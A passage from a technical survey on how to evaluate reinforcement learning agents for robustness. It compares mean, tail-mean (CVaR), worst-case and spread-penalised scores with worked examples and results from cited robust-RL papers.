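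Rigter and colleagues report the worst ten runs within the range but the average of all runs outside it. The reversal also appears when using averages for both tests. Within the range, the hardest-terrain agents have an overall mean 142 points below that of domain randomisation. On steeper terrain, their score drops by only 14 points, while domain randomisation loses 219 and WAKER-M loses 161. It is unknown how the methods compare on their worst runs on steeper terrain.

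This is probably because a length scale of 0.15 lies just beyond the corner of the range where these agents trained. Their low scores within the range came largely from gentler ground, which the steep test did not include. They even stood up better on the steeper terrain (956) than within the range (927). On stairs, which resemble neither kind of terrain, they fell behind WAKER-M but stayed ahead of domain randomisation.

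The same reversal occurs in the block-pushing task with a car-like robot. Within the training range, agents trained only in the largest arena did far worse at sorting than agents trained with domain randomisation. When the arena held one more block than any training arena, they put 64% of the blocks in the right zone, compared with 55% for the domain-randomisation agents.

The worst-10 mean still correctly ranked WAKER-M above domain randomisation on both new terrains, where the overall mean scored them equally. But it mixes losses from every part of the range. A tester who expects steeper ground in deployment would learn more from the agent's returns on the steepest tested ground, and from how quickly those returns fall as the slopes get steeper.

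*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested whether training on the worst episodes helps outside the training range. The study varied properties such as the mass of a pole or the friction of a robot's joints in six simulated tasks. It compared PPO, a standard training algorithm, with EPOpt, a version that updates the agent using only the worst 10% of episodes in each batch. EPOpt raised the success rate within the training range from 70.6% to 85.2%, and a combined score for three tests outside that range from 48.4 to 59.3.

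These gains came from three of the six tasks, and on the other three EPOpt did worse than plain PPO. A2C, another standard algorithm, gave no special weight to bad episodes. It scored lower than EPOpt with PPO within the range (76.6%) but higher outside it (63.7%). EPOpt's clear lead within the range did not extend outside it, where the difference between the two was small compared with the variation between training runs.

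### Larger shifts and combined shifts

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader comparison. The researchers tested the 17 training methods designed for robustness and six standard ones in their software library under 273 perturbation configurations. Each configuration is a specific change to the environment, such as weaker motors, noisy sensors or delayed commands. Most agents trained only under normal conditions or with small variations, then stopped learning before the test.

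For each configuration, Chen and colleagues take the mean result over 20 episodes and rescale it between two fixed reference values for the task. The main score is the average of these rescaled results over configurations and tasks. As with the curves in *UACER*, an agent that fails badly in a few configurations can still score well.

The main comparison covers 20 methods and 220 configurations across four levels of severity. For the walking and hopping robots, the mildest level sets gravity to 0.9 or 1.1 times its normal value, and the most severe sets it to 0.6 or 1.4 times. Both robust and standard methods score lower as severity increases, and the robust methods' lead shrinks from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. Someone who tested only mild shifts would therefore expect about twice the advantage that remains under severe ones.

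Some of this lead comes from the standard algorithms that the robust methods build on. Three methods that learn a generative model of the environment beat the average standard method by 9.8 points, but they beat the algorithm they extend by only 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 4.9).

A method's stated purpose also did not reliably predict its strengths. Among methods that learn by interacting with the environment, a form of domain randomisation intended for changes in physics did best on those changes, as expected, but also on delays. ATLA-SA, which was intended for disturbed observations, did best on those and on disturbed actions. Among methods that learn from a fixed dataset, the best method depended on the kind of shift. The comparison is not entirely even, because ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps and standard PPO for 2 million.

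Combining shifts lowered scores more than any single shift did. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest method of each type with several conditions changed at once. In the hopping task, they changed friction, mass, motor strength, pushes, motor noise and command delay. Both methods scored less than half their normal score in this task and in one where a robot arm pushes an object to a goal.

A good CVaR score in a test that changes one factor at a time gives no guarantee about combinations of changes. CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes equals the lowest average score that can be reached by reweighting the test conditions, with no condition made more than ten times as likely. Combinations have zero probability in such a test, and a tenfold increase leaves it at zero. Testing every combination is seldom practical. With six factors, each with a normal setting and four levels of change, there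 are 24 single changes but 15,625 combinations of settings. Drawing all six settings at random in every episode at least gives each combination some chance of appearing.

The size of a change also predicts its effect poorly. In another experiment, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction had to insert a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% when the images were blurred. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, but had almost no effect on performance.

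Measurements from the real system can show whether a test covers the intended use. For the battery task, logs from the physical robot showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. Both fall at the second of the four levels, so the simulated test included milder and harsher conditions than those logged. These measurements do not show how often rarer conditions occur, or whether delay and noise tend to rise together.

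### Harm that the return does not include

A test can cover the right conditions and still miss a problem if the return does not measure it. In one *RobustRLlib* task, an episode succeeds if a robot arm opens a drawer by more than 30 centimetres. The researchers separately record a cost for pushing the arm's joints towards their limits, with a budget of 20 per episode.

SPiDR-PPO and DR-PPO, a form of domain randomisation, both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes across 14 conditions outside their training ranges. However, SPiDR-PPO stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes, compared with 0% for DR-PPO. A tail statistic on success would not have distinguished them, because the earlier formula for pass-or-fail episodes gives both a 96% success rate in the worst tenth of episodes.

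The difference is unsurprising, because SPiDR-PPO was trained with a limit on the cost and DR-PPO was trained only for the task. No summary of the returns, whether mean, percentile or minimum, could have revealed this difference, because the returns did not include the harm.

Evaluators can fix this by recording the harm separately and reporting a tail statistic for it, computed over the highest values rather than the lowest. An average can hide the problem here too. If the joint cost is 0 in 90% of episodes and 150 in the other 10%, the average is 15, which is within the budget of 20, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes is 150.

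A similar problem appeared in a walking task with the humanoid robot Unitree G1. When commands reached the motors late, the two methods with the highest returns kept the robot upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. Chen and colleagues conclude that high performance is not evidence that a method is ready to move from simulation to a real robot.

### Agents that differ only when the tester intervenes

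Two agents can score almost the same on a test because it doesn't distinguish between two ways of solving the task. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with two agents that have to collect a reward in a small simulated room. One was trained with the reward placed anywhere in the room, and the other with the reward only in the southern quarter.

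When the test also places the reward only in the south, the two agents succeed 98.8% and 96.5% of the time. The researchers then moved the reward to other parts of the room before letting the agents act.

| Position of the reward | Trained on the whole room | Trained on the south |
|---|---|---|
| Test distribution (south) | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| West | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| East | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| North | 98.5% | 23.0% |

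In the worst tenth of episodes on the original test, the first agent succeeds 88% of the time and the second 65%. The second agent is therefore guaranteed a success rate of at least 65% in any deployment that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as in the test. This guarantee doesn't cover a reward in the north, because the test never placed one there, and the agent's success rate in that case is far below 65%.

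A new combination of familiar conditions can have the same effect. In another of their examples, the agent chooses between the two ends of a T-shaped maze. In training, the reward was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. An agent trained only in these mazes chose correctly about 99% of the time. When the researchers moved the reward without changing the floor, it chose correctly only about half the time, because it had learned to pick a side based on the floor.

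The original test included both floors and both reward positions, so checking the range of each parameter separately would not have revealed a gap. An agent trained on all four combinations went to the reward 99.6% of the time in either case. A tester can distinguish the two agents by changing the floor type and reward position independently, without knowing how the agents work inside.

Such an intervention requires an idea of what to change. Déletang and colleagues suggest dividing the conditions of interest into groups, estimating the success rate in each, and subdividing further where needed. In the room example, the groups were the four quarters of the room. An agent that failed only in one small corner would still do fairly well in the quarter containing it, and a deliberate search for failures might find that corner sooner. Neither approach helps with a condition that nobody thought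 to make adjustable.

### Robustness and resilience

All these tests measure robustness, meaning how little performance an agent loses when conditions change. Resilience here means the ability to recover after a disturbance. An agent may have either one without the other. For example, it may withstand small pushes but be unable to get up after a fall.

A small drop in score doesn't show that an agent performs well, since an agent that scored zero everywhere would have no drop. The agents that Rigter and colleagues trained on the hardest terrain lost little on steeper ground partly because they had scored poorly on gentler ground.

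Déletang and colleagues tested recovery directly in another maze. A floor tile at the start showed which way to turn at the end of a wide corridor. One agent had an internal memory, while the other had none and walked along the wall on the correct side, so that its position recorded which way to turn. Without interference, both agents reached the correct end at least 97% of the time.

Near the end of the corridor, the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with memory crossed back and reached the correct end in 99.6% of runs. The agent without memory continued along the wrong wall and succeeded in 10.7% of runs with one starting tile and 0.4% with the other. An ordinary test would not have revealed this difference, however many mazes it contained, because it never moved an agent off its path.

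The final result in this maze shows whether the agent recovered, but in tasks that give a reward at every step, the total may not. Suppose agents E and F normally earn 10 points per step and are each pushed halfway through a 100-step episode. E falls, earns nothing for 20 steps, then recovers fully. F stays on its feet but limps for the rest of the episode, earning 6 points per step. Both have a return of 800, so a test made up of such episodes would give them the same mean, worst-k mean and minimum. If the episode lasted 200 steps, with the push still at step 50, E would earn 1,800 and F 1,400.

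To measure recovery, a tester needs the rewards at each step. A simulator like that of Déletang and colleagues can rewind an episode and run it again from the same point with the same random numbers, once with the push and once without. If $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* without the push and $r'_t$ the reward with it, the loss at that step is

$$d_t = r_t - r'_t .$$

Each agent's losses add up to 200 over the 100-step episode. The largest loss at any step is 10 for E and 4 for F. E's loss returns to zero after 20 steps, and F's never does. Over many episodes, the tester can report the share in which the agent recovers and, for those episodes, the average of the longest tenth of recovery times.

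The timing of disturbances also affects what a score reveals about recovery. One of the hopping tests in *RobustRLlib* pushes the robot for about a tenth of a second every two seconds. A robot that needs three seconds to regain its rhythm never has time to do so, and would score about the same as one that cannot recover at all. Some tasks rule out recovery. In CartPole, one of the tasks Packer and colleagues used, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ends as soon as the pole tilts too far. The return measures how long the agent kept the pole up, not whether it could have raised it again.

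## When should the worst cases count for more than the average?

The choice between agents A and B from the first section depends on who will use them. A returns 100 with probability 90% and 50 otherwise, and B returns 95 with probability 99% and 0 otherwise. A company that runs thousands of episodes and a customer who gets only one could reasonably choose different agents.

### When the mean is the right choice

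The mean suits a user who runs the agent many times and cares about the total. A's total is higher than B's about two thirds of the time after 100 independent episodes, and about 95% of the time after 1,000.

This argument assumes that returns can be added across episodes. If a return of 0 means that B has destroyed itself, B has no later episodes in which to make up the loss. B would earn about 9,400 on average before its first failure, and A would pass that total in about 100 episodes. The argument also assumes that variants occur in roughly the tested proportions.

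People often object that averages permit rare disasters. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. The danger is greatest when the reward function penalises crashes too lightly. Suppose a faster driving style gains 1 point per trip but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing. If the penalty for a crash is a million points, the added risk loses 10 points per trip on average, so the slower style has the higher mean reward. If the designer has set the penalty at only 10,000 points, the average loss is 0.1 points and the faster style has the higher mean reward.

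A tail mean only partly corrects such a mistake. Averaging over the worst tenth of outcomes gives a rare crash ten times its usual weight, which raises the expected loss to 1 point, so the two styles tie. Correcting the penalty is more reliable, although Majumdar and Pavone warn that careless adjustments to a cost function can make a robot behave irrationally. They consider the average justifiable when the costs are known not to have a long tail.

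### When users bear their own bad outcomes

For an owner of 100 robots, one robot's good episodes can offset another's bad ones. If each robot runs the earlier agent, with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the average of 100 independent episodes has a standard deviation of only 10. The worst tenth of such averages has a mean of about 682, while the worst tenth of single episodes has a mean of 524.5. A customer who rents one robot for one episode has no other episodes to offset a bad one, so the tail mean for single episodes describes that customer's risk better than the overall mean does. The owner loses much of the benefit of averaging if a snowstorm affects the whole fleet at once.

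Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes each robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the average cost and an extremely cautious one for the highest possible cost. CVaR gives a deposit between the two. They propose six conditions for a sensible deposit. For example, if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit should be at least as large. The mean, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six.

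A tail mean (CVaR) is also useful to a user who doubts that the test shows how often each variant will occur, because it is a lower bound on average return as long as those frequencies change by no more than a certain factor.

Decisions based on a tail mean, such as the average return over the worst tenth of episodes, can depend on whether the user makes them before or after learning the environment variant. Suppose an agent always returns 45 on ice, while on dry ground it returns 0 in 5% of episodes and 90 in the rest. The worst tenth of episodes averages 45 on either surface. If half of all episodes take place on each surface, the worst tenth overall averages only 33.75. A user who requires at least 40 would reject the agent before learning the surface but accept it after learning the surface, whichever it was. Majumdar and Pavone describe the same inconsistency in tasks with several decisions.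 They propose applying the risk measure step by step, but concede that the result is harder to interpret.

### When one bad variant should decide

The minimum is appropriate when the conditions have no meaningful probabilities, such as moves chosen by an opponent, or when a requirement must hold in every condition. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one controller for many mass-produced robot arms, which differ slightly because of manufacturing errors. If the manufacturer promises that every arm will work, a good average does not help a customer whose arm fails.

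Critics object that the minimum score depends on a single variant, however improbable. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes that the environment is working against the agent. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the worst case, such as extreme weather or a power failure, is often extremely rare. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a car that would never leave the garage if its goal were never to crash.

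The objection is correct about the minimum, which gives the worst variant full weight whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion. It is much weaker against a tail mean. In the mean of the worst tenth, a variant that makes up 0.01% of the test gets at most 0.1% of the weight, so losing 1,000 points there would lower the score by at most 1 point.

A tester can also make the minimum less extreme. A minimum over every possible course of a trip favours never driving, because any trip could end in a crash. Tanabe and colleagues instead calculate the average return in each variant and take the lowest of these averages, so bad luck within a variant counts only in proportion to its probability. The tester still has to decide which variants to include. Leaving out a meteor strike, for example, is a judgement about probability, so testers who report a minimum should explain why they chose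 the limits of the tested range.

### Weights between the mean and the minimum

You and colleagues let the user choose how much weight the worst variants get. Their method, UOR-RL, ranks the variants by the agent's average return. Let *x* be a variant's position in this ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The weight is

$$W(x) = (\beta+1)(1-x)^\beta ,$$

where the user sets β (the paper writes *k*). With β = 0, every variant has the same weight and the score is the overall mean. With β = 1, the worst tenth of variants gets 19% of the weight. With β = 21, it gets 90%, so the score is close to the mean of the worst tenth.

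When β is a whole number, the score is the expected lowest result among β + 1 variants drawn at random. Setting β = 1 scores an agent by its expected result on the worse of two random variants. If each return of A and B stands for one variant, A ranks higher at β = 0, B ranks higher from β = 1 to 62, and A ranks higher again from β = 63. The user should set β before seeing the results, as with *k* in a worst-k mean.

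You et al. compared UOR-RL with four earlier methods on six simulated robot tasks, using six training seeds. One version of UOR-RL, which is given the probability of each variant, beat all four methods on the overall mean in every task and on the worst tenth in five of the six. The exception was Half Cheetah, where it scored 2,497 and the best earlier method scored 2,523. A second version, which is not given the probabilities, beat all four on the worst tenth in only two tasks. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

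These results do not show how much average return a cautious user gives up. UOR-RL appears to have trained a new agent for each β, and the tables give each agent's score only under the weighting it was trained for. In a separate experiment on Half Cheetah, raising β favoured the lower-scoring episodes relative to the higher-scoring ones, as intended.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly suggests that, when the reward itself is uncertain, a moderate setting may balance caution and optimism better than an extreme one.

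### Subtracting the spread from the mean

Another compromise is the lower confidence bound, which Flageat and colleagues borrow from Bayesian optimisation:

$$\mathrm{LCB} = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\sigma .$$

Here σ measures the spread of returns and the user chooses λ. Despite its name, this score is not a confidence bound on the mean. Flageat and colleagues illustrate it with two breakfast robots that have the same mean return. One cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, while the other always cooks a slightly plainer breakfast. Most users would probably prefer the second robot.

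Whether the score reflects this preference depends on the measure of spread. Flageat and colleagues recommend the median absolute deviation, the median distance between a return and the median return, because a few outliers hardly affect it. But failures are often outliers. If every superb breakfast scores the same, the first robot's median absolute deviation is zero, so the score does not penalise the burnt eggs. A and B also have a median absolute deviation of zero, so they rank by their means at any λ. If the score uses the standard deviation instead, B ranks above A once λ exceeds about 0.17.

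The choice of λ also needs care. On a four-legged robot task with random starting states, the SAC algorithm had a mean return of 7,269, while R-ES, an evolutionary method that trains for low spread, had a mean of 5,156. At λ = 2,000, the order reversed, with scores of 3,646 for SAC and 4,865 for R-ES. But the typical deviations were only 1.7 and 0.1 points. R-ES ranks higher only when λ is above about 1,270, and few users would give up 1,270 points of average return to reduce the typical deviation by one point.

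Subtracting the spread from the mean can favour an agent that does no better in any condition. Majumdar and Pavone show this for the mean and variance of costs. The same can happen with returns. Suppose one controller scores 9, 8, 7 and 6 in four equally likely conditions, and another scores 8, 8, 7 and 6. With λ = 1 and the median absolute deviation as the spread, the first gets 6.5 and the second 6.75. The second ranks higher only because its best result is worse. The mean, a worst-k mean and the minimum can never rank the second controller above the first.

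### How much average return does a better worst case cost?

Tanabe and colleagues trained agents for the worst case and reported both worst-case and average returns. Their algorithm, M2TD3, trains a neural network to predict the return for given physical parameters, such as friction and body mass. It adjusts the policy to raise the predicted return and the parameters to lower it. M2TD3 tracks five candidates for the worst parameters, because an agent may do badly under several different settings. On a pole-balancing task, tracking only one candidate reduced the worst-case return from 822 to 577.

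The researchers tested M2TD3 and other methods on 19 tasks with one to three varying parameters. They tried ten values of each parameter, giving 10, 100 or 1,000 variants per task, and ran the agent 30 times in each variant. The worst-case return is the lowest average return among the variants. All results are averages over ten training runs.

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation in 13 of the 19 tasks, while domain randomisation had a higher average return in 13. M2TD3 did better on both measures in six tasks, and domain randomisation did better on both in another six. In the remaining seven, M2TD3 did better in the worst case and domain randomisation did better on average.

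| Task | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, domain randomisation | Average, M2TD3 | Average, domain randomisation | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 3,840 | 3,510 | 4,510 | 5,250 | 69% |
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 | 26% |
| Ant 3 | 100 | −320 | 2,660 | 3,620 | 70% |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,610 | 2,120 | 4,350 | 5,790 | 75% |
| Hopper 3 | 284 | 210 | 850 | 1,500 | 90% |
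| InvertedPendulum 2 | 356 | 57 | 613 | 918 | 50% |
| Walker 3 | 1,940 | 1,320 | 4,270 | 4,480 | 25% |

The last column shows how much weight a user would have to put on the worst case, with the rest on the average, to be indifferent between the methods. On Ant 2, M2TD3 gains 2,490 points in the worst case and loses 880 on average, so it is the better choice if the worst case gets a weight above 26%. On Hopper 3, it gains 74 points and loses 650, so it is the better choice only if that weight is above about 90%. On Walker 3, both gaps are small compared with the uncertainty from having only ten training runs.

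Training for the worst case does not guarantee better worst-case performance. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that domain randomisation did better on both the worst case and the average in some tasks because optimising a worst case is less stable than optimising an average. They also tried a softened version of M2TD3 meant to improve average return, but it had a higher average than the original in only nine of the 19 tasks.

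A low worst-case score may reflect the training method more than the task. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, the worst-case score of IWOCS is about six times that of M2TD3 on Hopper 2, but about a fifth of it on Ant 2.

Zouitine and colleagues later retested M2TD3 on five robots with three varying parameters each. They rescaled the results so that ordinary training, which ignores robustness, scored 0 and M2TD3 scored 1. Domain randomisation scored 0.52 in the worst case and 1.68 on average. The adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues scored 0.33 in the worst case and −0.3 on average, so it did better than ordinary training in the worst case but worse on average. Large variation between runs makes many of the comparisons inconclusive.

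The size of the expected change matters too. On a small simulated problem in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), every policy trained for robustness beats the ordinary policy once the disturbance exceeds 0.6. A user who expects only smaller disturbances has less reason to choose a robust policy.

### Preparing for the strongest attack

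The same trade-off arises when an attacker disturbs an agent's observations. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue that preparing for the strongest attack can make an agent too cautious when attacks are weak or absent. They add that real attackers may have to get past well-protected sensors and may lack the computing power to find the strongest attack.

Suppose one policy scores 60 whether or not it is under attack, while another scores 100 without an attack and 55 under the strongest attack. A worst-case test favours the first policy by 5 points. But the second has the higher average unless the strongest attack occurs in more than about 89% of episodes.

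Liu and colleagues' method, PROTECTED, trains several policies with different strengths, then uses the returns from each episode to decide which policy to use more often. They compared a set of five policies with three methods that train a single policy for the worst case. They tested four simulated robots, each under no attack and under four kinds of attack. PROTECTED had the highest average return in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

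On the two-legged Walker2d, PROTECTED scored 6,319 without an attack and 5,803 under the strongest one. The best single-policy results were 4,178 and 2,722. Because PROTECTED outperformed the other methods in both conditions, these figures do not isolate the performance lost by preparing for the worst case. Some of the gain probably comes from having several policies to choose from.

This flexibility also has drawbacks. PROTECTED can take up to about 800 episodes to identify the best policy against an unfamiliar attacker, so a user who runs the agent only a few times may not get the reported performance. Training also takes about twice as long as it does for two of the earlier methods. Liu and colleagues prove that in some problems the number of policies needed for near-optimal results doubles with each step added to the episode, although three policies were enough to beat the other methods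 in their experiments.

### An agent that maximises its worst-case expected value

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents that cannot assign sensible probabilities to every possibility. An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities where they are available. For the remaining uncertainty, it considers a set of possible worlds and chooses the action whose lowest expected value across those worlds is highest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first reinforcement learning agent of this kind and tests it on simple choices between two slot machines.

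In one test, an agent chooses between two machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per step. Its largest regret is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per step. A classical agent that starts out convinced that the first machine is better can have a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per step. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a classical agent would also choose the second machine if it considered all the allowed probabilities equally likely. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in this test therefore depends on giving the classical agent a bad starting belief.

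A second test shows more of the trade-off. One machine gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the machine that rewards more often also has a small chance of taking away 1,000 points. The classical agents start with an estimate of how common risky worlds are, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepares for either kind of world. The table shows total expected regret per run, so lower is better.

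| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Classical, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Classical, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Classical, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

When almost every world is risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a classical agent that expects the world to be safe, and exactly as well as a classical agent that estimates the risk correctly. When almost every world is safe, its median regret is about 100 times that of the classical agent, because it keeps avoiding a machine that is usually harmless. Worst-case reasoning is most useful here to someone who has no reliable estimate of the risk.

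The problems are very small, with two machines and a few possible payoffs each. The agent doesn't have to track a changing state, as a robot crossing terrain does. Aryal and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to continuous states, large sets of possible worlds and neural networks.
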